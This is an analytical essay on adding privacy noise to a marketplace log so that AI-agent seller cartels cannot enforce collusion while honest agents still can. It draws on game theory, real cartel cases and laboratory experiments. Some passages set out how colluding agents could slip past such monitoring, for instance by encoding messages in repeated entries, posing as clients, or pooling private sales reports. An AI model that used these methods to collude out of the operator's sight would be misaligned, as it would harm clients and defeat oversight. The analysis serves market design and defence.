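The strongest objection is that the two sellers and the two partners can enforce exactly the same agreements if their payoffs, patience and signals are the same. The theorems behind the thresholds also apply to both pairs. The result of Pai and colleagues covers all repeated games, and the bound of Sugaya and Wolitzky is just as general, so at δ = 0.99 the partners too need an ε of at least 0.040 to cooperate in every round.

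The ranges in the table exist only because the honest agents have better payoffs than the cartel. With equal payoffs, noise can easily end honest cooperation before it stops a cartel. Agents who meet a stranger every round need an ε of about 1.2 to cooperate if they follow Stern Judging, and above 2.2 if records show only an agent's own actions. The two sellers meet the same rival every time and, if they are patient enough, can sustain a price-war cartel at any ε above 0.405.

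Honest trade can also match a price war exactly. In an example from Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper on many players, one seller chooses high or low quality and any number of buyers decide whether to buy. High quality costs the seller 1, and the seller earns 2 if everyone buys. Each buyer gains 1 from high quality and loses 1 from low. After a record of low quality, the buyers stop buying with some probability. If η is the chance that the record misleads them, the best average payoff for everyone is

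(1 − 3η)/(1 − 2η).

With randomised response, η is 1/(1 + e^ε), and the formula becomes 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), which is the price-war bound with g and π both equal to 1. It reaches zero at ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, so trade collapses at that noise level regardless of the number of buyers.

One noise level could stop a cartel and spare honest partners if the partners were more patient, but existing theorems guarantee this only when the difference in patience is very large. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's prisoner's dilemma, the detectability that guarantees players 90% of their surplus is about 170 times the level below which they cannot keep that much. The guarantee therefore requires 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor, to be about 170 times smaller for the partners than for the cartel. If the cartel looks about ten thousand rounds ahead, the partners must look about 1.7 million rounds ahead. A smaller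 difference might be enough in practice.

### Larger stakes

The thresholds depend on how much an agent gains by cheating relative to what it stands to lose. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves them all unchanged, so although honest exchange may have more at stake than collusion, the absolute size of the stakes makes no difference.

Some honest work should do well on this measure, such as a job where a supplier might save a few cents of computing by skipping a check but lose contracts worth many dollars. Other work will do badly, such as a single large job that the supplier could abandon after payment. The operator needs these ratios, but nobody appears to have measured them in a market of AI agents. If honest exchange has b/c = 10 and the operator assumes that g/π is 0.5, an ε of 0.3 looks safe. But if g/π is really 0.2, a price-war cartel survives at any ε above 0.18, and no single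 noise level can both stop the cartel and spare honest exchange.

The cartel's ratio, g/π, depends on what it sells. Suppose n sellers offer identical goods, clients always buy the cheapest, and competition drives profit to zero. Under the agreement each seller gets 1/n of the profit, and a seller that slightly undercuts the others gets nearly all of it. The ratio is then n − 1, and the threat of a price war can't sustain the agreement at any ε up to ln n, which is 0.69 for two sellers and 1.61 for five. Honest exchange needs a b/c above 3 when ε is 0.69 and above 1.5 when ε is 1.61. The cartel can't avoid this limit by raising prices only modestly, because the ratio is the same at every price up to the monopoly level. Even in this case, which is the most favourable for noise, ε must be below about 0.10 to guarantee that collusion fails between two sellers who can target their punishments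 and have a δ of 0.99. Honest exchange then needs a b/c of 20.

When goods differ, as in the earlier market where the competitive price was 2/3, a cartel can sustain some small price rises at any noise level. If the operator adds the most noise that honest exchange with b/c = 10 can withstand, a price-war cartel could still raise prices by about 8% and keep 16% of the full collusive surplus. With b/c = 50, the operator could add enough noise to hold the rise below 2%. In such markets, the operator has to decide how much collusion to tolerate in order to preserve more honest exchange.

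### Habits and scores

Clients can still sort suppliers by how often they deliver when noise makes threats useless, because sorting doesn't depend on deterrence. At ε = 0.133, a client needs about 2,500 entries to tell a supplier that delivers 95% of the time from one that delivers 50%. At ten jobs a day, collecting those entries takes about eight months, and the supplier's software must stay the same throughout.

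A seller looking for cartel partners could also search the log for pricing programs that never undercut a rival, if any exist. The seller would need about as long a record as the client does. It would not have to deter these programs from undercutting, so the theorems about incentives would not protect the operator.

Clients might still have an advantage because they need only a score, while cartel members want to know who undercut last week. For a supplier with 100 completed jobs and an ε of 0.4 for each job, a client can estimate the delivery rate from randomised entries with a standard error of up to 25 percentage points. If the operator instead publishes the number of successful deliveries with Laplace noise, the noise contributes an error of only 3.5 points, with the same privacy guarantee for each job.

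The gain applies only to sorting. One bad job changes the distribution of the noisy score no more than it would change a single randomised entry, with detectability of at most 0.144 for the score and 0.162 for the entry. A supplier that delivers only out of fear of a bad record therefore has slightly less to fear from the score. A score for pricing, such as the number of sales below the usual price, would also help a cartel identify members that habitually undercut the others. The advantage to clients comes from publishing scores for delivery but not for price.

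### Group size

Honest communities are often larger than cartels, which makes them easier to disrupt with noise if the log publishes totals. With the Laplace noise from the earlier example, publishing the fraction of 500 agents who paid for a common service gives each agent an ε of 0.04, while publishing the fraction of three sellers who undercut gives each seller an ε of 6.7. The community can therefore hardly detect a member who stops paying, while the cartel can easily detect an undercutter.

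Separate entries remove this disadvantage but don't reverse it. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite eBay and Airbnb, where each rating concerns one person, so the information grows with the number of users. Communities where only one side is tempted to cheat, as in the example with one seller and many buyers, also avoid this disadvantage.

Larger cartels are weaker when their members are tempted to cheat and can only punish everyone at once. This doesn't help an operator worried about two or three sellers. Size also weakens an honest community that tries to discipline its members by threatening to shut down the common service.

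### Reviews over long histories

Clients and cartels can both average over long records. In *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, Radner (1985) showed how to base rewards and punishments on an average. In his model, a principal hires an agent whose effort raises the chance of success in each period. The principal sees the successes but not the effort. He pays a fixed reward for R periods and then counts the successes, rather than reacting to each failure. The agent passes if the count is at most B below the average that proper effort would produce. If the agent fails, both sides revert to their ordinary short-run behaviour for M periods, and then a new review begins.

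Radner lets the margin grow faster than the square root of R but more slowly than R itself. Random variation in the count grows only with the square root, so a diligent agent almost never fails a long review. The margin also shrinks as a share of the total, which leaves less room to shirk. If both sides are patient enough, their payoffs can be made as close as one likes to the efficient level.

A cartel could review a seller's log entries in the same way. At ε = 0.4, a seller that keeps to the agreement for 10,000 rounds collects about 4,013 bad entries on average, with a standard deviation of 49. If the cartel fails any seller whose count is more than three standard deviations above that average, an obedient seller fails about one review in 740, and a seller that always undercuts is certain to fail. A seller that undercuts in 3.7% of rounds fails about 7% of reviews, so the cartel can enforce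 its agreement well but not perfectly.

The members also have to care about what happens after 10,000 rounds, which requires a δ of about 0.9999. At δ = 0.99, a useful review lasts about 100 rounds. The same three standard deviations then amount to 15 bad entries, and a seller could undercut in three quarters of all rounds before its expected count reached the limit. A tighter limit would punish obedient sellers more often. Radner notes that reliable evidence takes time to accumulate, so the more an agent discounts the future, the less a later punishment deters it. He adds that an agent stops working once it has met its quota or fallen too far behind to meet it. Sellers who can see their own running totals would do the same.

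Hiding the totals until the end of the review removes that problem, but patient players gain little from it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, compare games in which everyone sees each signal with games in which only a mediator does. Pooling signals over many rounds makes the evidence more precise, but this benefit is almost cancelled by the need for larger rewards and punishments, which leave less room to move future profit from one member to another and force the group to destroy more of it. In games with finitely many actions, the payoff lost to imperfect monitoring shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ) when signals are public. Hiding the signals can divide that loss by at most a factor on the order of √(ln(1/(1 − δ))), which rises only from 2.1 to 3.0 as δ goes from 0.99 to 0.9999.

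The result assumes that members can shift future profit among themselves. When they cannot, withholding feedback brings large gains, according to earlier work that Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss. Publishing the log in batches helps price-war cartels because it withholds feedback.

Real cartels have checked compliance with quotas over long periods. Harrington reports that members of the lysine cartel told one another their sales every month but enforced their quotas every quarter. Harrington and Montero (2014) describe a cartel that monitored sales weekly but apparently expected members to meet their quotas over the calendar year. Sales departed much less from the plan over a year than over a week. Harrington and Montero point out that this could reflect chance rather than discipline, because independent weekly errors partly cancel out. Over 52 weeks, such errors would shrink by a factor of about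 seven relative to total sales.

None of this changes the thresholds of 0.133, 0.040 and 0.013, because the theorem behind them covers every strategy, including reviews. But the price-war threshold of 0.405 doesn't cover a review scheme in which members with different totals behave differently. Honest partners can use reviews too. A patient client that judges a supplier on its last thousand entries will reject far fewer good suppliers than one that looks only at the latest entry.

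### Different noise for different fields

The most promising difference between clients and cartels is the information they want. A client needs to know whether a supplier delivers safely and on time, but has little use for past prices because it can ask for the current one. A cartel needs to know prices and sales. The operator could therefore add heavy noise to prices and quantities and light noise to everything else.

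In one example, two sellers share about 200 jobs a week and set prices weekly, with a δ of 0.99 per week. To rule out constant collusion, the operator must limit the total information about one pricing decision to what a single entry reveals at ε = 0.040. Undercutting affects both a seller's price and its sales. The detectability of two separately randomised entries roughly adds up, so each must have an ε of about 0.028.

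| Field | Weekly entries for each seller | ε | Entries that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | One: below the usual price or not | 0.028 | 50.7% |
| Quantity | One: well above the usual share or not | 0.028 | 50.7% |
| Delivery | 20 jobs chosen at random: on time or late | 2 | 88.1% |
| Safety | Every reported incident | 7 or more | at least 99.9% |

The delivery entries work well for clients, who can tell a 95% supplier from a 50% one after one week with an error rate of about 7%. But telling a 95% supplier from a 90% one takes about a year and a half.

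Records of safety incidents need much less noise because incidents are rare. If one job in a thousand causes an incident and ε is 2, more than 99% of the entries reporting one are false. A report is more likely to be true than false only if ε is above 6.9, which adds so little noise that the operator might as well publish accurate records of rare and serious events.

Price and quantity entries that are true 50.7% of the time are almost useless to anyone, so the operator would lose very little by leaving those fields out. For fields describing a single seller, the main design decision is therefore which ones to publish, and noise matters significantly only in the delivery record.

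### How delivery records can expose a cheat

The design fails if the delivery record reveals sales. Suppose the operator lists every job instead of a fixed sample. When both sellers charge the agreed price, each gets about 100 jobs, with a standard deviation of 7 if clients choose independently. If A undercuts and wins 150 jobs, its record contains 150 delivery entries, seven standard deviations above the usual 100. Flipping some entries from "on time" to "late" does not hide how many there are. The members would then be in the situation that Harrington and Skrzypacz model, with hidden prices and visible quantities, and could have A compensate B for the extra sales. Naming the client in each entry would be worse, because B could see which of its customers had moved to A.

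A fixed sample of 20 jobs per seller solves this as long as every seller completes at least 20. For smaller sellers, the operator would have to wait until they had done enough jobs, and even the length of the wait would reveal something about their sales.

Delivery outcomes can also depend on price, because a seller that undercuts gets more work and may fall behind. If its share of late jobs rises from 5% to 10%, the 20 delivery entries together have a detectability of 0.243. That makes them as informative about the pricing decision as a single price entry with an ε of 0.49, far above the limit of 0.040. Even with no price or quantity entries, the record would stay within that limit only if undercutting changed the late rate by no more than about 0.4 percentage points. Agents that can buy more computing power on demand might meet this condition, but sellers with limited capacity probably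 would not.

Before choosing a noise level for any field, the operator therefore has to measure how much that field changes when a seller cuts its price. Quality scores, response times and complaint counts could all rise or fall with the amount of work a seller gets. Even a field with no natural link to price could carry messages if a seller can easily influence it.

Hiding records well also carries risks. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* identifies conditions under which members who divide the market among themselves find collusion easier when they see rivals' prices and sales less precisely. Members can also tell one another their sales directly, and Harrington and Skrzypacz, in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, find conditions under which they have an incentive to report them truthfully.

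### Different noise for different readers

The operator could instead give clients an accurate log and sellers a noisy one, but it would need to know which agents are clients. On the open registries that Xiong and colleagues examined, where most reviewers behaved like Sybils, a seller could probably pose as a client. It could also become a real one by placing a small order with its rival. A closed marketplace that verifies its members would be better at telling clients from sellers, though many agents are both. Keeping two versions of the log would also bring back the disagreements about reputations that make Stern Judging fail.

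A marketplace could go further by keeping the exact log private and showing each client only a list of suppliers recommended for their delivery and safety. Suppliers would still have a reason to deliver, because they would lose their place on the list for bad work. Rivals would learn only each supplier's position. But if lower prices improve a supplier's ranking, a cartel member that undercuts the others will move up, and they can see this by searching as clients. Leaving price out of the ranking prevents this, but suppliers could still collude using other information. Hoerner and Jamison (2007) show in *Collusion with (almost) no information* that sufficiently patient suppliers can approach the highest collusive profits even if each learns only whether it won the customers.

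This arrangement gives the marketplace control over what everyone learns, and the marketplace may share the sellers' interests, for instance if it takes a percentage of each sale. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study an intermediary that observes demand or costs and discloses them selectively to maximise the sellers' collusive profit. The best policy for the sellers hides some of that information and, under some conditions, leads to prices above the monopoly level. An operator free to choose which fields to blur could do so to help the cartel.

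## When blurred records help a cartel or are bypassed

The case for noise fails if cartel members don't want accurate records or can get them outside the log. Members who have divided the clients among themselves may find it easier to keep their agreement when they know less about one another. Sellers who can learn of a price cut from their own sales, a rival's website or each other don't need the log.

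### Why members might prefer to know less

Information can hurt a cartel by helping its members find more profitable ways to cheat. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) gives the example of two sellers who each bring a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. Ice cream sells on sunny days and umbrellas on rainy ones, and the price falls if both bring the same thing. Without a weather forecast, they can agree to bring different goods, and each expects half the monopoly profit. With a forecast, both bring whatever is in demand and split a smaller profit. But information also helps a cartel detect cheating and match its prices to demand, so the overall effect depends on the market.

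Better information most clearly hurts a cartel when its members divide the market and stay out of one another's territory. Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem assumes that a member always notices when another enters its home market, and that it needs to know only its own costs and local demand to set the best price there. The theorem also assumes that members can see one another's costs, though a second version drops this. Under these conditions, records of rivals' prices and sales don't help members enforce the agreement or set prices, but they do show where demand is strong and therefore where breaking the agreement would be most profitable. More precise records can therefore raise, but never lower, the patience members need to keep the full monopoly profit.

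Blurring records can help a cartel only modestly. In one of the paper's examples, ten sellers each have a home market where demand is high or low and tends to persist. With the paper's illustrative values and a 90% chance that demand persists, a home market earns about 3.1 per period. A member that sees only total sales can gain at most 10.4 by invading the other markets, while one that sees every price and sale can gain 12.7. By calculation, the cartel needs a δ of at least 0.79 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so coarser records help only cartels with a δ between those values.

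This is compatible with Kandori's result that a noisier public signal never makes new agreements possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend that result to markets where demand changes, if every member observes the changes and acts only on public information. In the example with ten markets, members cannot see demand in other markets, so records of past sales help them predict it.

Accurate records also remain best for cartels in some standard markets. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite a companion result showing this for price competition between sellers of different goods with linear demand, which includes the earlier market where the competitive price was 2/3. In other markets, a cartel may do best with moderately accurate records. If members sometimes fail to notice an intruder, they need some information to catch it, but too much would show the intruder when to intrude. The best level of precision falls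 as demand becomes more persistent, because old records then remain useful to a cheat for longer.

Hiding information from sellers can help a cartel even when demand is steady. In one example, a seller is so impatient that it will charge a low price that keeps its rival out only if it can charge a high price in the next period. If the rival knew which periods had the high price, it would enter in those. A mediator who gives the first seller its instructions privately can keep the rival from knowing, so both sellers stay in their own markets. The proof works only for a discount factor δ between 0.148 and 0.149, although a version with one much larger market works when the rival's δ is 0.949.

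Some real cartels chose to hide members' individual sales from one another. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel in Italy passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. The copper plumbing tubes cartel first collected each producer's sales in a spreadsheet, but by 1998 it had switched to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. Both cartels also divided up markets or customers. But as Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge, cartels may share only totals simply because firms are more willing to report their sales if rivals won't see them. Of the four cartels they found that relied heavily on coarse information, three also protected home markets, compared with ten of the other 20 in Harrington's survey. They call this evidence weak and the correlations statistically insignificant.

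Dividing the market is common, however. By one classification they report, 12 of 22 major industrial cartels in European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2005 allocated customers or territories. Noise is unlikely to stop agents that do this, because an agent usually knows when one of its regular clients has gone elsewhere. It might even help a few such cartels. Publishing exact prices would be a poor remedy, because it would not make most of these cartels harder to sustain and would give accurate records to cartels that need them to catch price cuts.

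### The secret bid in Kumatori

A Japanese case shows how secrecy can protect a cartel from its own members. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2021), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied builders in the town of Kumatori who took turns winning public contracts. The town awarded each contract to the lowest sealed bid. The builders chose a winner in advance, and the others bid higher. The risk to the cartel was that an intended loser would undercut the winner.

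Suppose the town will pay at most 150 million yen and assume, as in the paper's model, that building costs nothing. An intended loser that cheats forfeits its future turns, which are worth 100 million yen today. If it knows that the winner will bid 150 million, it can bid slightly less and make almost 150 million, which is more than it forfeits. The winner therefore can't safely announce a bid above 100 million.

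The winner can raise the average price by choosing its bid at random and keeping it secret. It could bid 150 million two thirds of the time and otherwise draw a lower bid, so that its bid exceeds any amount b between 100 and 150 million with probability 100/b (b in millions). A loser that bids b then expects b × 100/b, or 100 million, which is no more than it would forfeit. The winning bid averages about 141 million instead of 100 million. This calculation holds the value of future turns fixed, although higher profits would also make those turns worth more.

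The court record from Kumatori fits part of this account. In August 2006 the builders bid for a housing complex whose maximum price was about 17.5 times the average for their other auctions. The designated winner bid 630 million yen, and the others bid between 705 and 723 million. The gap was 11.4% of the maximum price. In the other auctions it averaged 0.94% and never exceeded 4%. According to the court, the organisers set the losing bids above 700 million to make it hard for the other builders to guess the winning one. They also gave the losers their instructions on the day of the auction instead of two days earlier, and kept the project documents from them until the day before.

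The model predicts that the winner chooses its bid at random, but the record shows only that the winner hid its bid. That bid was also a future action, whereas an agent log describes past ones. Kawai and colleagues assume in their model that all bids become public after the auction, so the builders can see who cheated. Adding noise to those results would weaken the ring's ability to punish cheaters and would not help the winner hide its next bid.

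### Noise as a shared coin toss

Cartels sometimes need a random event that all members can see, for instance to start a price war after only some bad signals or to decide by lot who serves the next client. Noise in a public log could provide one. If sellers A and B both obey the cartel, then at ε = 0.4 there is a 24% chance that only A's entry is bad and the same chance that only B's is. They could agree that the seller with the bad entry gives up the next large contract.

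This gives cartel members little they don't already have. Any unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result, would work as well, and members couldn't influence it by cheating. The price-war bound also still holds when members share a coin, because tossing it before starting a price war doesn't change the ratio between the expected punishment for cheating and the cost of false alarms. Many theorems about public signals assume a shared coin.

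Sugaya and Wolitzky note that noisier signals can help firms that lack a mediator by giving them new ways to coordinate. This matters more when the signals differ between readers. Everyone sees the same result of a public coin toss, so it can't be used to instruct one seller to charge a high price without another seller knowing. Separately randomised copies of the log might make that possible to some extent, which is another reason to draw the noise once and show all readers the same entry.

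### What sellers learn from their own business

Agents can also look for signs of price cuts in their own sales, as Stigler's firms did. In the earlier example of two sellers who share 200 jobs a week, A's undercutting takes 50 jobs a week from B, or seven standard deviations, so B needs no other evidence. Even if the price cut took only 0.3 jobs a week from B on average, B's sales would be as informative about it as a log entry with an ε of 0.040.

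Sales are weaker evidence of a price cut when demand fluctuates, because B can't tell whether A took the missing clients or they never came. If the weekly total has a standard deviation of 30 jobs, a loss of 50 is only three standard deviations. Noise in the log can therefore matter if demand is erratic or a price cut takes little business from any one rival. If demand is steady and there are few sellers, the noise thresholds calculated earlier don't apply, because they assume that the log is the only source of information.

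Posted prices are an even better source. A seller that suspects a rival can pose as a client and ask for a quote. At δ = 0.99, a detection chance of about one in 200 deters the two sellers, so one unannounced request every 200 rounds on average would be enough, provided the rival couldn't tell it from a real client's and offered every client the same price. Verified identities and private quotes would make this harder, but clients benefit from comparing prices freely.

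An honest client can judge a supplier it has used by the work it received, but it can learn about one it hasn't used only from records or other clients. If sellers can easily watch one another without the log, adding noise to it mostly takes information away from clients.

### Comparing notes

Sellers whose own evidence is weak can pool it. Suppose a seller undercuts 50 rivals and takes one job a week from each. A rival that normally gets 100 jobs a week, with a standard deviation of 10, will not notice. That rival's sales alone provide about as much evidence as a log entry with an ε of 0.1. If all 50 rivals add up their sales, the combined loss is 50 jobs and the standard deviation is 71, so the total provides as much evidence as an entry with an ε of about 0.8. This assumes that the rivals' sales fluctuate independently and that the rivals report them truthfully.

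Cartel members have a reason to lie in their reports if low sales lead to a price war. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) shows how a cartel can make honesty worthwhile by punishing disagreement between reports. In this model, two players see private signals that arrive at random. The signals nearly always arrive together when both players cooperate, but they arrive separately more often if either player cheats.

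In one example, each player receives signals at a rate of 0.2 per unit of time whatever anyone does, so a player can't detect cheating from their own signals alone. Signals that only one player receives arrive at a rate of 0.01 when both cooperate and 0.1 when either cheats. Without communication, the players always cheat and earn nothing. If they tell each other what they saw and sometimes punish disagreements, they can earn up to about 0.89 of the full gain from cooperation. They lose the other 1/(10 − 1) under the likelihood-ratio formula behind the price-war bound, because cheating makes a disagreement ten times as likely.

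Players benefit from reporting truthfully because a player that has received a signal knows that the other probably has too, so lying would make a disagreement more likely. The chance that the other has also received one is 97.5% if both cooperate and still 75% if one has cheated. An earlier paper by Awaya and Krishna, *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), applied the same idea to Stigler's problem of secret price cuts, with sales as the private signals. This works only if the sales of sellers who keep to the agreement rise and fall together, and a price cut weakens that correlation.

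Discussing the log itself does not help members in this way, because they all see the same noisy entries and have nothing to compare. No processing of those entries can reveal more than the privacy guarantee allows. The extra information comes from sales that the operator doesn't control.

Delaying the log does not stop such talk either. In *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, Spector (2019) found that self-reported sales can help a cartel even if nobody can verify them until the true figures become public. Members can use the reports to shift business between themselves after an unexpected change in market shares, which reduces the need for price wars.

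A mediator that can inspect cartel members' books makes their reports more reliable. According to Harrington, industry groups and accounting firms audited members of the vitamins, plasterboard and citric acid cartels. Agents might use a program that receives each member's exact sales and returns only instructions. The earlier limit on mediators covers only those that rely on the noisy log, so it would not apply to such a program.

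### Totals in a market of two

Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, show that publishing total sales can help firms collude, although competition authorities have generally treated totals as safer than individual figures because a total does not show who cut prices. In their model, each firm's sales vary so much that firms can't monitor one another, and industry profits stay low. Total sales vary much less, so a price cut by one firm is very likely to raise the total noticeably. If a trade association publishes accurate totals, the firms can earn close to monopoly profits without learning who cheated.

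Noise can hide such a change only if the operator protects the whole pricing decision, not just each sale. Suppose a price cut brings ten extra jobs into a market that normally has 200 a week. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 35 jobs gives each job an ε of 0.04, but under the group rule the pricing decision has an ε of up to 0.4. Protecting the decision itself at 0.04 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 350 jobs, which would make the published total useless.

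When there are only two firms, each can work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. Awaya and Krishna report that, for this reason, the Japan Fair Trade Commission refused to let producers of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, exchange even aggregate figures. Larger groups can have the same problem if members compare their sales. For example, four members of a five-firm cartel can subtract their combined sales from the total to find the fifth's.

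Differential privacy is designed to protect a firm's data even from a reader who knows everyone else's. When cartel members subtract their own sales from a noisy total, the noise remains, so a rival's figure is as well protected as before. But the noise affects only the published total, so the members can still learn the rival's prices if its clients tell them what they paid.

### Anonymous offers in Alberta

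Alberta's electricity market removed names from its trading reports but added no noise. Power companies there offer blocks of electricity at chosen prices for each hour, and the system operator accepts the cheapest blocks until demand is met. About ten minutes after each hour, the Historical Trading Report listed every price and quantity offered, without the companies' names. A company could change its prices up to two hours before delivery, so it could respond to a rival's offer about four hours later.

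*Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Brown, Eckert and Lin, 2018) showed that readers could often identify the companies anyway. From May 2010 to August 2013, the cents in TransCanada's prices followed a code. On the first day of the month, prices ended in 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 or 60 cents. Each ending rose by a cent the next day, and the cycle restarted every seven days. Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5% of TransCanada's offers above $100 per megawatt-hour fitted this code. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82% to 87% of the time.

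Another company, Capital Power, sometimes made a series of at least four offers exactly $1 apart. Most rivals would have been right only about a third of the time in attributing such a series to Capital Power, because a competitor's prices often looked similar. But the series tended to accompany high prices. In busy hours, the company offered about 45% of its electricity below $800 when the series appeared, and more than 75% when it didn't.

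Some offers were recognisable by their size, without any code. Capital Power made 92% of the high-priced offers of exactly 51 megawatt-hours, and TransAlta made all of those for 230 megawatt-hours, perhaps because of the sizes of their plants. Removing names from an agent log could fail in the same way if an agent's usual job size or working hours identified it.

Brown and colleagues also found that two large companies changed their offers with a delay that suggests they were using the report. One of them reacted differently to different rivals, which suggests it could tell some of them apart. Neither finding proves that the companies had an agreement.

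A random change of a few dollars in each published price would have destroyed TransCanada's code and blurred Capital Power's. Sellers can still send a message through a noisy log by repeating it. Identifying one of five companies takes about 2.3 bits, and a randomised entry at ε = 0.4 carries at most 0.028 bits. The message would therefore need at least about 80 entries, which a busy agent could produce in a day. At ε = 0.04, the message would need about 8,000 entries.

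The province's market monitor faced much the same choice as the operator of an agent log. In March 2013, the Market Surveillance Administrator invited companies to suggest ways of masking or delaying the data that would remove the risk of coordination while keeping any benefits for competition (*Historical Trading Report Working Group*, 2013). That August, it alleged that large companies had used the report to push up prices, citing examples from ten days. It proposed publishing offers grouped into price bands. According to PYMNTS, a trade news site, the system operator called the effect on prices "miniscule" in the long run.

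In May 2017, the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered an end to the report's publication. A majority found that the report had strengthened companies' market power in certain conditions and could help them signal to one another, but did not find that it had led to coordination in any specific instance. Brown and colleagues point out that the evidence at the hearing didn't cover pricing patterns, so the commission did not rule on the codes.

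Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, estimated that the report raised prices by an average of $2.48 per megawatt-hour, or 4.2%, between 2010 and 2015. They calculated this by removing the changes companies made to their offers after reading it. Olmstead and Ayres worked for the market monitor, which based its case on an earlier version of these results. Brown and colleagues criticise calculations of this kind because companies might have made different initial offers had they known they couldn't adjust them later. The estimate concerns companies acting alone, each using the report to judge how high a price it could charge. If it is right, hiding recent offers can lower prices even in a market without a cartel.

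Neither study shows what happened after publication stopped, because the data in both end before 2017. TransCanada stopped using its code in August 2013, when the monitor published its allegations. The report still appeared every hour for almost four more years, so losing access to the data cannot explain the change.

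## What experiments show about cooperation and collusion under noise

Experimenters can change the noise while holding everything else fixed, which nobody could do in Alberta. People in the laboratory generally cooperate less as a shared signal becomes very noisy, but they still keep nearly half of the gains from cooperation at a noise level where, in theory, no price war could enforce an agreement. Experiments with pricing programs have mostly either added noise to demand or concealed rivals' prices from one seller, so they provide less evidence about adding noise to a shared log than they might appear to.

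### One noisy number for two players

Aoyagi and Fréchette had 240 students play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player chose low or high output. If both chose low output, each earned 25 points. If both chose high output, each earned 16. If only one chose high output, that player earned 28 and the other earned 15. After every round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing (δ = 0.9).

Both players then saw the same number, which was 20 if both had chosen low output, 18 if only one had and 16 if neither had, plus a random error whose size differed between groups. Their earnings were averages that didn't depend on the error, and they saw them only when the game ended, so they couldn't use them during the game to work out what their partner had done. The theorem of Pai and colleagues requires this condition.

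The noise followed the Laplace distribution, and one player's choice moved the number by 2, so ε was 2 divided by the scale of the noise. The experiment's designers were not studying privacy, but they tested the Laplace mechanism at ε = 2, 0.5 and 0.2. With g = 3 and π = 9, the price-war bound gives the same theoretical maximums that Aoyagi and Fréchette derived for their game.

| What players saw | ε | Most of the surplus that price wars can sustain | Share of the surplus players earned |
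|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number | no limit | 100% | 85% |
| Noise of scale 1 | 2 | 95% | 77% |
| Noise of scale 4 | 0.5 | 49% | 70% |
| Noise of scale 10 | 0.2 | 0% | 47% |
| No number | 0 | 0% | 27% |
| Exact choices, but a new partner every round | no limit | 0% | 42% |

Each increase in noise reduced earnings by a statistically significant amount. The largest drop came between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, a range that includes the price-war threshold for these payoffs (ε = 0.29). The effect was therefore in the direction the theory predicted, and was strongest roughly where predicted.

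The theory was less accurate about how much players earned. With little noise, they earned less than they could have. At ε = 0.5, they earned more than a price-war agreement could sustain, which suggests that some of them passed up profitable chances to cheat. At ε = 0.2, their earnings were statistically indistinguishable from those of players who met a new partner every round. Noise at that level seems to have removed most of the benefit of meeting the same partner repeatedly, but players were still willing to cooperate, as they were with strangers.

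That willingness depends on the payoffs. Aoyagi and Fréchette chose payoffs that would encourage cooperation, and they note that in an earlier one-shot experiment by Dal Bó, cooperation had fallen to little more than 5% by the end. It may also depend on who is playing. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested hardly cooperated when they met only once, so agents might cooperate less under strong noise than these students did.

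Average earnings were almost the same in every group at first but differed substantially by the third game, as players gained experience. By the last game, 85% of first-round choices were cooperative in the groups where the theory allows cooperation, compared with 41% in the others. An operator who tested a noisy log for only a few rounds could miss this difference.

In most groups, the strategy that best fitted the players' choices depended only on whether the latest number passed a fixed threshold. Players were also fairly tolerant. When they could see exactly what had happened, those who had cooperated while their partner cheated cooperated again in the next round 43% of the time. The experiment can't show how people use targeted punishments, because a single number does not identify who cheated.

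### Separate entries and more lenient players

The experiment in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) is closer to a log with an entry for each agent. It recorded each player's choice as cooperation or cheating, with a 10% chance of error, which is randomised response with an ε of about 2.2. Each of the 206 participants saw either their partner's exact choices, the noisy entries for both players, or only the noisy entry for their partner. The game again continued with probability 0.9. Payoffs had the same random element in all three conditions, so it could not explain differences between them.

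| What each player saw | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's exact choice | 65% | 46% |
| Both noisy entries | 73% | 58% |
| Only the noisy entry for the partner | 61% | 46% |

These figures come from the last four games of each session. Over all rounds, players with the shared noisy record cooperated significantly more than those with the exact one. This is surprising because pairs who stopped cooperating permanently after any recorded defection would have kept only 37% of the surplus, since at least one of the two entries is false in 19% of rounds when both players cooperate.

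The players avoided this by becoming more lenient. With exact information, players using the most common cooperative strategies retaliated after a single act of cheating. With noisy entries, players using any of the common cooperative strategies left at least one bad entry unpunished. The published version of *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) concludes that such changes in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise.

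Leniency would help both honest partners and cartel members survive false entries. The experiment also used far less noise than the threshold of about 0.31 that an operator would need to stop a price-war cartel with these payoffs. Other experiments with light noise had conflicting results. Aoyagi and colleagues report that Fudenberg and others also saw cooperation rise when they introduced a little noise in a 2012 experiment, whereas Aoyagi and Fréchette had seen it fall.

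There is a limit to how far leniency can go before cheating pays. Consider a player who sees only the partner's latest entry and cooperates more often after a good one than after a bad one. Let η be the chance that an entry is wrong, and scale the surplus to 1. In the simplest equilibrium of this kind that Aoyagi and colleagues describe, the chance of cooperation after a good entry must exceed the chance after a bad one by

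g / [δ(1 − 2η)(1 + g)].

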